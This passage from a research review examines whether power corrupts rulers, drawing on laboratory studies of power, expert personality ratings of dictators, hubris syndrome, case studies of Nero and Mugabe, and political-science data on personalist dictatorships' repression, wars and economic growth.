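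Lammers and colleagues (2017) defend the recall task, arguing that its effects depend on how easily the memory comes to mind. Boredom or annoyance could also interfere. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, notes that the online workers who often take part in these studies widely dislike the task.

"Power posing" has a similarly mixed record. The idea was that standing in an expansive posture would make people feel powerful, change their hormones and lead them to take more risks. Cuddy helped to start this research and defends it in *state of the science*. She has good evidence that the poses make people feel more powerful, including six preregistered studies, whose methods were public in advance, and a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 9,779 participants. But larger replications did not find the changes in hormones and risk-taking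 that had made the idea famous.

The Stanford prison experiment has held up worse. Besides the problem of who answered the advertisement, there is the problem of sample size. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* points out that a small group of young men could not represent the full range of human personality. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier studied the experiment's archives and concluded that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and what result they hoped to get. The behavior of guards who are following instructions is some evidence about obedience, but very little about what people do when nobody is above them.

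*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that made people feel powerful for a short time. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no significant overall effect of power on helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour.

On average, participants who recalled having power differed from the comparison groups by −0.03 standard deviations, and those who got power through an assigned role or similar arrangement differed by −0.10. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, so the lack of a clear average effect is not just because recalling power is too weak a manipulation. Individual experiments, however, found large effects in both directions.

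Power made participants more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what they did, enough to put the average powerful person above roughly three quarters of the comparison group. When nobody could see, it made them less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, although that estimate is just compatible with no effect. If this is right, powerful people are kind partly for the sake of their reputation. An unconstrained ruler would no longer need other people's admiration, though he might still enjoy it.

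These two numbers are much less certain than they look. Only 23 of the 106 results came from studies where it was clear whether others could see what participants did. The published table also lists more than a dozen results with a negative effect beside a range centred on a positive one, so one of the signs must be wrong in each case. Not all recent work suggests that power makes people less kind when no one can see. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) concentrates on helpful acts that do nothing for a person's status, and concludes that having power encourages them more than being respected does.

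Together with Sabey's much larger meta-analysis, this makes release the explanation best supported by laboratory experiments, though not by a wide margin. Power makes people more ready to act, but they don't all act in the same direction. There is some evidence that power also changes people, but it comes from a few studies of entitlement, moral reasoning and reciprocity, and they don't all show the same kind of change.

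### An hour in charge and a lifetime of rule

The leaders in Bendahan's longer experiment were about 21 years old, earned $59 on average, and gave no orders that anyone had to obey. If rulers change because they hear only agreement for twenty years, or because a first killing makes the next one easier, an experiment like this could not detect it. Its failure to find gradual corruption over fifteen rounds is therefore almost no evidence about how power affected Mao or Stalin.

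Researchers also can't ethically let participants do anything very bad. Taking 60 points from a stranger is evidence about greed, but a person can be greedy without wanting to hurt anyone. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how many people would torture or kill if they had complete impunity.

In some ways, laboratory conditions may make power look worse than it is. Another $20 mattered more to the students than another palace would to a very rich ruler. The followers were also anonymous and could not plead, so they were easy to ignore. But the students knew that experimenters would see their choices, and many people behave better when they are watched.

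Random assignment makes these experiments informative, but it also makes their leaders unlike real rulers, who are not chosen at random. If power has the worst effect on people who crave it, as the studies of entitlement and dominance suggest, then averages across ordinary students will understate its effect on the people who actually get it.

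## The personalities of dictators and how they change in office

Dictators usually spend years pursuing power, and people who want it that much may differ from everyone else before they get it. Psychologists have tried to measure the difference by asking experts to rate leaders, most of whom the experts have never met. The ratings suggest that autocratic politicians are more callous and self-important than other politicians, but provide much weaker evidence on whether holding office made them that way.

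### The dark triad and sadism

The dark triad consists of three traits. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with a need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to deceive and use people for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Many researchers add a fourth trait, sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. Sadism is especially worrying in a ruler whose power is secure, because that security would not remove the motive to hurt people.

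People have these traits to different degrees, so estimates of how common they are depend on which cutoff researchers use. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of people have psychopathy. *What is malevolence?*, an overview of research on dark traits, notes that the rate falls to 1.2% on a stricter checklist that gives more weight to crime. It also cites rates of 1.9% and 6.2% for narcissistic personality disorder. Machiavellianism has no comparable rate because researchers measure it on a scale rather than diagnose it.

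Estimates for sadism vary even more. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* cites a rate of around 7% for mild sadism among students. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. This doesn't mean that 17% of people are sadists, because some of them may have been thinking of one person who had wronged them.

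The share of dictators with psychopathy depends on how strongly selection favors it. If 4.5% of people have psychopathy and they are five times as likely as others to become dictators, about 19% of dictators will have it. If they are fifty times as likely, about 70% will. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably differs between dictators chosen by a party congress and those who win a civil war.

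### Rating leaders from a distance

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compares 14 successful right-wing politicians whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán, Duterte and Trump, with 143 other candidates. The 157 candidates ran in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. More than 1,800 scholars rated them, about six per candidate, scoring each personality trait from 0 to 4.

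The autocrats averaged 3.05 on psychopathy, compared with 2.15 for the others. The gaps were smaller on narcissism (3.39 against 2.77) and Machiavellianism (2.83 against 2.18). Part of the difference is associated with being right-wing, since other right-wing candidates averaged 2.55 on psychopathy.

Nai and Toros give the main psychopathy gap as 0.67 standard deviations, but that figure matches a formula for two groups of equal size. With 14 autocrats and 143 other candidates, the same test result implies a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. A gap that size would put the average autocrat above more than eight in ten of the other candidates.

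The meaning of the gap is less clear. Scholars who rated Duterte's callousness already knew about the killings in his war on drugs. The raters also leaned slightly left on average. Nai and Toros chose the 14 autocrats themselves, and their survey had only two questions per trait and none about sadism. All 14 had come to power through elections, so the results may not apply to people who seize power by force.

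The ratings also don't separate the traits leaders had before taking power from those they developed in office. Putin had dominated Russia for 18 years by the 2018 election, so his scores could reflect either. Trump is a clearer case because the survey took place after the 2016 election but before he took office. He received the highest narcissism score of all 157 candidates, which the presidency can't have caused, although decades of running his own company may have contributed.

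The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and his co-authors have studied more extreme rulers, using a 225-item questionnaire on personality disorders that one person can fill in about another. Five historians of Hitler completed it about him for *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007). Eleven Iraqis later completed it about Saddam Hussein. One South Korean psychiatrist rated Kim for *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009). The average person scores 50 on each scale, and only about 2% of people should score above 70.

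| Scale | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |

The three profiles are very similar. That may be because dictators have similar personalities, or because raters have similar ideas of what a dictator is like. The historians agreed fairly well about Hitler, with a median correlation of 0.72, but they had presumably read many of the same books. Kim's only rater came from a country still formally at war with North Korea, and Coolidge and Segal acknowledge that they don't know how biased he was. None of the three dictators had a mild record, so we can't tell whether a gentler autocrat would have scored lower on the questionnaire.

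Ratings like these are partly circular. A historian who knows that Saddam had people tortured will probably agree that he enjoyed hurting people, which raises his sadism score. Someone may then use the score to explain the torture. Althaus and Baumann (2020) raise a similar problem with their own argument in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They suspect that journalists and historians notice more signs of bad character in leaders who did great harm, and overlook them in leaders who did more good. Researchers could avoid much of this by rating only letters, school reports and other evidence from before a ruler had power, with the ruler's name removed. But for many dictators little of that evidence survives, and some of what does is propaganda.

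### Are malevolent rulers the main danger?

Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" if they are very high in at least some dark traits. They argue that such people often rise, partly because they want power more than others do and partly because anyone unwilling to murder or betray is at a disadvantage where there is no rule of law. Once in power, Hitler, Stalin and Mao presided over some of the largest atrocities in history. With advanced AI, a similar person might rule permanently, with nobody left to restrain him.

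The best evidence for this view is cruelty that gained the ruler nothing. After a failed plot to kill him in 1944, Hitler had the plotters' hangings filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Fear can explain why he had the plotters killed, but not why he would enjoy watching them die. However, Speer is a doubtful witness because he spent his later life distancing himself from Hitler.

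The obvious objection is that the examples are hand-picked. Althaus and Baumann contrast these three dictators with autocrats who seem to have been kinder, such as Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew, but one could as easily list vain and ruthless leaders who killed few people. A better comparison is between Stalin and his successors Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who broadly shared his ideology but did much less harm. But personality was not the only difference between them, since Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him and did so in 1964.

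Dictators also have practical reasons for cruelty. Many purge generals to help prevent coups, so a purge is weak evidence of an unusual personality. Coup prevention doesn't explain why some rulers also kill huge numbers of farmers, who could never have staged a coup. Althaus and Baumann concede that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider social harms is "fairly weak", and that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities.

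Althaus's later work focuses on those ideologies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. One of the two exceptions is Leopold II's Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed. It treats leaders' personalities as one cause among several.

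Fanaticism and dark traits can occur in the same person. Stalin probably had strong dark traits, but *What is malevolence?* points out that he also repeatedly risked prison for communism. Someone can also be a fanatic without enjoying cruelty, and a test for psychopathy or sadism might not detect such a person. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently wanted some people to suffer unbearably forever. These respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was 19–25%. Few of these people can be clinical psychopaths. Most probably think of their view as justice, and a ruler who shared it would not give it up just because he felt safe.

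### Hubris syndrome

Dark traits are fairly stable through life, so their presence in dictators is better explained by who gains power than by the effects of holding it. The best-known proposal that power itself alters personality comes from David Owen, a neurologist who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. In 2009 they described a "hubris syndrome" that appears only after someone has held substantial power for some time. They thought it most likely when a leader has had overwhelming success and faces few constraints.

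They listed 14 signs. According to HuffPost's *Creon's Fatal Flaw*, an article by Owen, seven of them are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two more belong to other recognized disorders. The remaining five are specific to the syndrome:

- The leader treats the nation's interests and his own as identical.
- He speaks of himself in the third person or as "we".
- He is certain that history or God will vindicate him.
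- He becomes restless, reckless and impulsive.
- He is so sure that a policy is morally right that he ignores its practicality, cost or likely results.

A diagnosis requires at least three of the 14 signs, including at least one of these five. This is a low threshold, since a prime minister would meet it if he worried too much about his image, said "we" when he meant "I" and expected historians to take his side.

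Another problem with the definition is that Owen and Davidson count someone as a case only if the signs appear after he gains power, so finding cases can't show that power caused them. Ambitious people have good reasons to hide their contempt for others until they have won. If they then stop hiding it, they will seem to have changed even though they haven't. Psychiatrists can't easily check, because a leader with the syndrome is unlikely to agree to an interview. Speech provides some evidence of change. Leaders whom researchers considered hubristic came to say "we" more often relative to "I", but a leader might pick up that habit without any change of character.

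Owen (2011) says in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* that the syndrome tends to fade as a leader loses power. If he is right, holding power probably causes it, and a ruler who never lost power would never recover. But he also says that its exact relationship to narcissistic personality disorder is unknown, and that only about half of people with that disorder still have it at follow-up. So a leader whose arrogance fades may have had narcissistic personality disorder instead. Owen and Davidson also mainly studied American presidents and British prime ministers, who faced elections, courts and a critical press. Dictators might change much more, but these cases can't show that.

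### Nero and Mugabe

Two rulers with a reputation for starting well and ending badly are less clear examples of corruption by power than they first appear.

Nero became emperor of Rome in 54, at sixteen, because his mother Agrippina had married the emperor Claudius and persuaded him to adopt her son. For several years the philosopher Seneca and Burrus, the commander of the guard, handled much of the government, and ancient writers remembered this period fondly. When Nero had to sign a death warrant in these years, he supposedly said he wished he had never learned to write. In 59 he had his mother killed. In 62 Burrus died and Seneca withdrew, and Nero ordered the deaths of his former wife Octavia and two noblemen with family connections to the throne. After a plot against him in 65, he executed many people or forced them to kill themselves, including Seneca.

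But Claudius's own son Britannicus, the most obvious rival, died at dinner about four months after Nero's accession. Ancient writers say that Nero poisoned him, though some modern historians suspect epilepsy. If it was murder, Nero was killing people before power had much time to change him. Most of his prominent victims were possible rivals or suspected plotters, which fits insecurity as a motive. His biographer Suetonius favored an explanation closer to release, that Nero's vices had been part of his nature from the start and he had merely indulged them more discreetly when he was young.

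Historians also disagree about whether Nero or his advisers deserve credit for the good years. The main surviving accounts come from men who wrote at least a generation after his death, for an elite he had persecuted. He also had admirers, and after he died, impostors won followers in the eastern provinces by claiming to be him.

Tacitus, one of those writers, recorded much the same disagreement about an earlier emperor, Tiberius. He quotes a senator who believed that absolute power had transformed Tiberius, but he himself concludes that Tiberius followed his real inclinations once he no longer felt shame or fear.

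Robert Mugabe spent about a decade as a prisoner of Rhodesia's white-minority government before winning the 1980 election that brought Zimbabwe independence. He promised reconciliation, kept the old regime's intelligence chief in his job and expanded schools and clinics. In 2000, after he lost a constitutional referendum, his supporters seized white-owned farms and attacked the opposition. When he came second in the first round of the 2008 presidential election, his supporters killed and beat so many people that his opponent withdrew from the runoff. The subtitle of Heidi Holland's 2008 biography describes him as a freedom fighter who became a tyrant.

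But the worst killing came early. Between 1983 and 1987, an army unit called the Fifth Brigade killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000, mostly from the Ndebele minority that supported Mugabe's rival Joshua Nkomo. Within a year of independence, Mugabe had arranged for North Korea to train the brigade. The historian Stuart Doran argues that Mugabe and his party sought supremacy from the beginning. If he is right, the early moderation was largely tactical.

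The timing of the killing best fits insecurity. Nkomo merged his party into Mugabe's in 1987, and Mugabe became a president with more formal power than before. For about a decade afterward there was much less killing, until he was again in danger of losing. It should have increased if power had simply corrupted him or freed him to do what he already wanted. Still, most politicians who fear a rival do not send soldiers to kill thousands of villagers. Insecurity helps to explain when Mugabe used violence, but his willingness to use so much of it probably came from his character or from his years of guerrilla war.

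Nero and Mugabe are also a biased sample, since both are famous for getting worse. Augustus helped draw up death lists with hundreds of names on his way to power, but ruled more mildly once he had no serious rivals.

### Heirs and coup leaders

Comparing rulers who inherited power with rulers who seized it could separate selection from the other explanations. Heirs get power by birth, while coup leaders usually have to deceive colleagues and risk bloodshed. If selection accounts for most cruelty, heirs should be less cruel on average.

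Genetics gives another reason to expect this. Althaus and Baumann put the genetic share of differences in adult personality at roughly 30–50%. Suppose it is 40%, and a dictator is three standard deviations above average in callousness while the mother of his children is average. By the usual formula, his children would average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, leaving aside the effects of their upbringing.

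However, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Heirs may feel safer than coup leaders because people accept their right to rule, so if heirs behaved better, security could be the reason. Researchers would need to compare rulers who faced similar threats. Some heirs also have to compete for the position. Kim Jong-il, the heir among Coolidge's three dictators, spent years building support in the party while relatives fell out of favour. His sadism score was as high as Saddam's, which is slight evidence against selection as an explanation, but the score comes from one rater who knew how Kim had ruled.

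Neither Nai and Toros nor Coolidge and Segal compared heirs with coup leaders, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so using evidence of the rulers' character from before they took power. Economists have compared growth under hereditary and other rulers, but growth depends on much besides the ruler's character. Anyone who used AI to seize a country would have chosen to seek power, as coup leaders do, so the fact that some heirs ruled more gently might not be very reassuring.

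## How personalist dictators treat citizens, rivals and other states

Political scientists mostly compare dictators' regimes rather than their characters. In a personalist dictatorship, the ruler can ignore everyone around him, while other dictators have to consult a party or a council of generals. Personalist dictatorships torture and kill more than party dictatorships do, their rulers start more wars, and they seldom turn into democracies. But they don't restrict speech or religion noticeably more than party dictatorships do, and researchers often disagree about which dictatorships are personalist.

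### How researchers measure personal rule

Geddes, Wright and Frantz first gave each regime a single label, such as "military" or "personalist", for as long as it lasted. A junta whose chairman gradually sidelined the other generals therefore kept the same label throughout. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* describes the political scientist Milan Svolik's objection that the labels overlap. Because each label measures a different aspect of politics, it is hard to say objectively when a party dictatorship has become a personalist one.

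Geddes and her co-authors later added an index that scores each dictator every year. It uses eight questions, four about the party and civilian government and four about the security forces:

- Does getting a government post depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
- Did he create a new party to support him after he took power?
- Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee missing, or a rubber stamp for his decisions?
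- Does he personally control the security apparatus?
- Does he promote officers loyal to him or his group, or make other officers retire?
- Has he set up a presidential guard, paramilitary units or another new force loyal to himself?
- Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

The researchers combine the yes-or-no answers into a score between 0 and 1 using item response theory, a method also used to score tests. It gives more weight to the questions that best distinguish dictators with a lot of personal power from those with little.

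The last question complicates research on repression, because killing officers without trial is itself repression. Unless researchers leave that question out, personalism and repression will correlate even if personal power doesn't affect how a ruler treats anyone else. This overlap is probably small, since a few dozen officers make little difference to a whole country's record.

New dictators concentrate more on controlling the armed forces than on controlling the party. Their scores usually rise fast in the first years and level off after about twenty. This rise is partly misleading because dictators last about nine years on average, and half last no more than about five. The averages for the twentieth year therefore include only dictators who stayed in power that long, and they may have been stronger from the start.

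The threat of a coup by his colleagues is the main thing that stops a dictator from taking more power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list several circumstances that make a coup less likely. If his supporters are split into factions, he can bargain with each separately. Oil money lets him reward people without sharing power, and a foreign ally may protect him. Even a failed coup can help him, because it gives him a reason to act against his rivals while they are too weak to stop him.

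### Disagreement over which rulers are personalist

Blattman and colleagues, whose main subject is economic growth, compared six measures of personal rule, including the label and the index. A third, by Gandhi and Sumner, includes how many posts the ruler holds and whether his close relatives hold office. The other three cover formal limits on the executive, oversight by courts and legislatures, and how many branches of government can veto a change of policy.

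Within autocracies, the correlations between these measures range from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. If two measures each classed half of all autocracies as personalist, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that they agreed in 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. By contrast, eight common measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all have correlations of 0.73 or higher.

The six measures broadly agree that Pinochet's Chile was a personalist dictatorship. But even the label and the index differ over Iran, under both the Shah and the ayatollahs, and the six measures classify Mao's rule inconsistently. So many people died under Mao that reclassifying him could change the result of any comparison that counted victims. Some of the worst years are also missing from the data. Polity, which supplies the measure of formal limits, has no scores for Congo in the 1990s and early 2000s,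 when Mobutu's personalist regime fell apart and war followed.

The measures can still be useful despite their low correlations. A ruler may control his generals but not his courts, so a measure of one kind of control needn't match a measure of the other. But results based on one measure may not hold for another.

Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* finds that personalism is statistically unrelated to common measures of democracy. Blattman and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union after Stalin, a full dictatorship with a fairly institutionalized leadership. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez held a great deal of personal power even though the country kept some features of democracy.

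### The trend in personal rule

Personal rule has probably become more common, but the best-known figures are old. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* reports that 23% of dictatorships were personalist in 1988 and 40% more recently. However, Geddes, Wright and Frantz's regime data stop in 2010, and the share can rise without any new personalist regimes. For example, if there were 100 dictatorships, 23 of them personalist, and 42 of the others became democracies, personalist regimes would make up about 40% of the remaining 58. The collapse of communist party regimes after 1989 must have raised the share somewhat in this way. It is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because Escribà-Folch and Timoneda show that dictators' average score on the index rose fairly steadily from 1950.

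Evidence since 2010 is less systematic. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* lists Russia, Belarus, China and North Korea among today's personalist dictatorships. China stands out because Xi Jinping has taken over powers that party leaders shared for decades after Mao's death.

Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study the gradual concentration of power in every kind of regime, since it doesn't necessarily end in personalist dictatorship. The *Democracy Report 2026* from V-Dem, a research institute that rates countries' political systems, describes a rapid concentration of power in the American presidency. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third in the United States in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. The measure concerns one of the limits that personalist rulers lack, though it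 isn't comparable with an index of dictators' control over their generals.

### Violence and civil liberties

Researchers distinguish two kinds of repression. Governments violate "physical integrity" when they kill, torture, abduct or imprison their opponents, and they violate civil liberties when they restrict speech, assembly, religion or movement. In a 2007 study of 137 countries between 1976 and 1996, the political scientist Christian Davenport found that single-party governments generally repressed people less in both ways than other autocracies did, a pattern he called a "tyrannical peace". He thought a mass party keeps rulers in contact with the population and gives them ways to influence people without force, which personalist rulers tend to lack.

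*Single-Party Autocracies, Ideology, and Repression* (Møller and Skaaning, 2013) extended the period to 2007, measured each liberty separately and treated monarchies as their own group. It confirmed only part of Davenport's findings.

| Type of regime | Violence, compared with single-party regimes | Restrictions on liberties, compared with single-party regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist | More | No clear difference |
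| Military | More | Fewer on speech and association |
| Monarchy | Less | More on association |

The differences in violence may not be large, because single-party regimes scored only slightly better than personalist and military ones before any statistical adjustment. But the main analysis controls for how violent each government was the year before, so it may understate the harm done by a regime that has stayed equally brutal for a decade.

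Møller and Skaaning suggest that party regimes restrict liberties as much as other autocracies do because many have an ideology, which gives them reasons to interfere with people who aren't opposing them. Having party members in every village also makes this interference easier. Communist regimes restricted all four liberties more than other autocracies did, but they were not clearly more or less violent. Most of them were decades old in 1976, when the data begin, and many had replaced mass terror with more selective violence. The data therefore exclude Stalin's purges and Mao's famine, and the finding that party regimes are less violent applies mainly to those of the late twentieth century.

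Alemán (2021), in *The Grim Reaper*, found a similar division in data on 121 countries going back to 1946. Communist regimes restricted expression, association and foreign travel, while military regimes tortured and killed people outside the law. Alemán thinks officers are more likely to overreact to threats because armies are closed and hierarchical, so officers hear fewer opposing views than the leaders of a broad party do. In Argentina, officers planned a campaign against the left before their coup in March 1976. Their written orders did not mention illegal methods, but Alemán cites an estimate that the campaign killed 20,000 to 30,000 people. The government made victims disappear so that it could deny the murders while still terrifying everyone else.

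Sharing power among several generals did not protect the victims of Argentina's junta. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) compares juntas with military strongmen, individual officers whom other officers can't restrain. It finds that both are more likely than civilian dictators to abuse human rights and get involved in civil wars. The generals in a junta may restrain their leader to protect their own interests, but they have less reason to object when he tortures students.

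Parties, too, may moderate a leader only if some of their members can still refuse him. Alemán notes that Stalin's Great Terror, Mao's Cultural Revolution and the rule of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia all took place under communist regimes that were highly personalist in practice.

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses a graded measure of personalism instead of fixed labels and concludes that repression increases as a dictator gains personal power. Blattman and colleagues, however, say personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than institutionalized ones. Both could be right, since a dictator may become more violent as he gains power and still repress less than a one-party state with informers in every workplace.

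### Loyal security forces

Personalist rulers choose their security forces carefully because troops can turn on them. In 1958 Iraq's monarchy mobilized troops to support the king of Jordan, but they marched on Baghdad instead and killed the royal family. In 1991, after the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein faced uprisings while the United States publicly called for a coup. He created a Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with relatives and members of loyal tribes, who expected to lose a great deal if he fell. No coup or uprising removed him before the American invasion of 2003.

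Chin, Song and Wright (2022) argue in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that many dictators survive by keeping security forces that are personally loyal to them. In their view, people are less likely to rise up against such a ruler. If they do, the forces will treat them more harshly, and democracy is less likely to follow. Troops chosen for loyalty may be bad at fighting wars, but shooting unarmed people takes little skill. A former mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya recalled that they "would kill three or four in the front of the crowd" and the rest ran away.

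If Chin and colleagues are right, statistics on violence may make some of the most frightening regimes look mild, because a dictator whose subjects no longer dare to protest has fewer protests to suppress violently. In Turkmenistan, security forces broke up protests of a few hundred people in 1995 before they could grow, and drove many dissidents into exile. Mass uprisings occur in less than 4% of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Researchers disagree about whether personal rule protects dictators when protests do happen. Grundholm (2020) argues that personalist dictators are more likely than others to fall.

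### Does personal power cause repression?

After the Gulf War, Saddam was in danger, so he took closer control of his security forces and put down revolts. If many dictators respond to danger this way, personal power and repression will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other.

Fear probably explains at least part of the correlation between personalist rule and heavy violence, because failed coups lead dictators to take more power. An invented example shows how threats could produce this correlation even if personal power had no effect on violence. Suppose that 60% of threatened dictators use heavy violence but only 20% of safe ones do, however much personal power they have. If three quarters of personalist dictators are under threat, compared with a quarter of other dictators, then 50% of personalist dictators will use heavy violence, compared with 30% of the others.

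One way to separate the two explanations is to study rulers who gained power without facing a new threat, for example because oil prices rose or a foreign ally offered protection. If they also became more violent, personal power would be the more likely cause. Møller and Skaaning found that autocracies with more oil revenue allowed less freedom of association and religion but were not clearly more violent. This is only slight evidence that personal power doesn't cause violence, because they compared countries with the same type of regime, which removes much of the effect oil might have by making regimes more personalist.

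Personal power may also lead to violence because it removes the people who would have objected. A party committee might refuse to approve a massacre if its members feared they would be next, but a committee of the ruler's own appointees probably wouldn't. Both causes can apply at once, since a threat gives a dictator a reason to use violence and personal control leaves nobody to stop him.

The low level of violence in monarchies also suggests that rulers use violence partly out of fear. Møller and Skaaning think monarchs need less force because many people accept their rule as traditional and because monarchies last longer than other autocracies. But royal families can restrain a king as well as make him feel safe, and the low level of violence doesn't show which effect is responsible.

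### War and nuclear weapons

A dictator's colleagues may stop him from attacking a neighbour even if they do nothing for his victims at home, because losing a war could ruin them too. Geddes et al. find that military strongmen start more international wars than either juntas or civilian dictators. Strongmen and junta leaders are all officers, so military training can't easily explain the difference. Geddes et al. suggest that strongmen may start more wars out of fear, since a strongman has more reason to expect exile, prison or assassination if he loses power. Presumably he hopes that winning a war will protect him.

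Jessica Weeks puts more weight on the lack of restraint. She finds that civilian dictatorships in which powerful insiders can punish the leader are no more warlike overall than democracies, but that personalist rulers start more conflicts. She also argues that the people who become personalist rulers tend to be more willing to use force.

In later work, Weeks finds that personalist rulers do worse in the wars they start but often stay in power after losing. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed and ruled for another twelve years. When Argentina's junta lost the Falklands War in 1982, its leader, General Galtieri, fell from power within days. But the junta had started that war too, so the risk of punishment doesn't always deter leaders from going to war.

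Bad information may be another reason for these defeats. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup told Science Norway that Putin expected an easy victory in Ukraine because his intelligence services had given him inaccurate reports.

Christopher Way and Weeks (2014) find that personalist dictators are also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that the weapons appeal to these rulers because they worry about their own survival, and that few people can stop them from starting a programme. Saddam and Gaddafi both tried to build a bomb and failed.

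### How personalist regimes end

Juntas can give up power more safely than strongmen. Officers who hand the government to civilians can return to the army, and they may prefer going back to letting political quarrels split the army. Geddes and colleagues find that juntas tend to end peacefully and be followed by democracy. Strongmen more often fall to insurgents, popular uprisings or foreign armies, and democracy rarely follows.

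Party regimes usually last longer than personalist or military ones, because a party can replace its leader and carry on. The regimes of military rulers who create a civilian party last three times as long on average as those of military rulers without one. A ruler has to survive for a while before he can build a party, though, which may explain part of the difference.

A personalist regime often has nobody who can take over. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen told Science Norway that when a personalist dictator dies or loses power, his whole regime has a more than 50% chance of collapsing. Turkmenistan's regime survived the death in 2006 of its ruler Saparmurat Niyazov, who had put up a gold statue of himself that turned to face the sun. His successor started a personality cult of his own.

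When personalist regimes collapse, they are the least likely of all dictatorships to give way to democracy, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that they are more likely to leave a failed state behind. The ruler's supporters have reason to keep fighting after he has gone. In 2003, the United States disbanded the Iraqi army and purged officers who belonged to Saddam's party. This confirmed what his guards had always feared, and many Sunnis joined an insurgency.

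## Economic results under autocrats and the search for benevolent ones

Economists who compare kinds of regime have found that institutionalized autocracies grew about as fast as democracies, while personalist dictatorships probably grew more slowly. Economists have also estimated how much individual rulers contributed, and a few autocrats do seem to have made their countries much richer. The most famous of them, Lee Kuan Yew, led a well-organized party and had to win elections, although the usual argument for dictators is that he made Singapore rich because nobody could stop him from doing what was sensible.

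### Average growth

Blattman and colleagues compared growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. At those rates, an economy would more than triple in fifty years under either of the first two and roughly double under a personalist dictator.

Personalist dictators may tend to take over countries that were already doing badly, so these averages don't show that personal rule slows growth. Blattman and colleagues therefore use a dynamic panel model, which compares each country with itself at other times so that lasting differences such as geography don't affect the result. The model also removes the effects of events that hit all countries in the same year, such as a world recession. Finally, it controls for the country's income in each of the previous four years, because otherwise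 a slump that helped a strongman seize power would be counted as an effect of his rule.

Under some measures of personal rule, income per person falls by about 1% in the first year after a democracy becomes a personalist dictatorship. The loss then builds up because the economy starts each year from a lower level. If personal rule takes away another 1% every year, and 96% of the existing loss carries over from one year to the next, income would be about 8% lower after ten years and 16% lower after twenty-five.

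But the result depends heavily on how one measures personal rule, as one might expect when the measures agree so little.

| Measure of personal rule | First-year change in income per person, compared with democracy | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner's index, with one list of autocracies | −0.96% | Yes |
| The same index, with another list of autocracies | −1.15% | Yes |
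| Lack of vetoes by other branches of government | −0.90% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' label | −0.24% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' yearly index | +0.12% | No |
| Weak formal limits on the executive | +0.14% | No |
| Weak oversight by courts and legislatures | +0.03% | No |

Only three of the seven pairings show a clear penalty, and two of those use the same index. Geddes and colleagues' yearly index gives more weight to control of soldiers and police than Gandhi and Sumner's does, and it shows no penalty. Perhaps a dictator can control his army completely and still leave businesses alone. Institutionalized autocracies never do clearly worse than democracies, but the estimates are rough enough to miss a first-year loss of half a percent.

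The likely causes of the penalty also depend on the measure. By Gandhi and Sumner's index, personalist dictatorships have less private investment but not less public investment, which fits Olson's argument that people won't build what a ruler may seize. By the measure based on vetoes, fewer children in these dictatorships go to school and more die young, as selectorate theory would predict when a ruler has few supporters to please.

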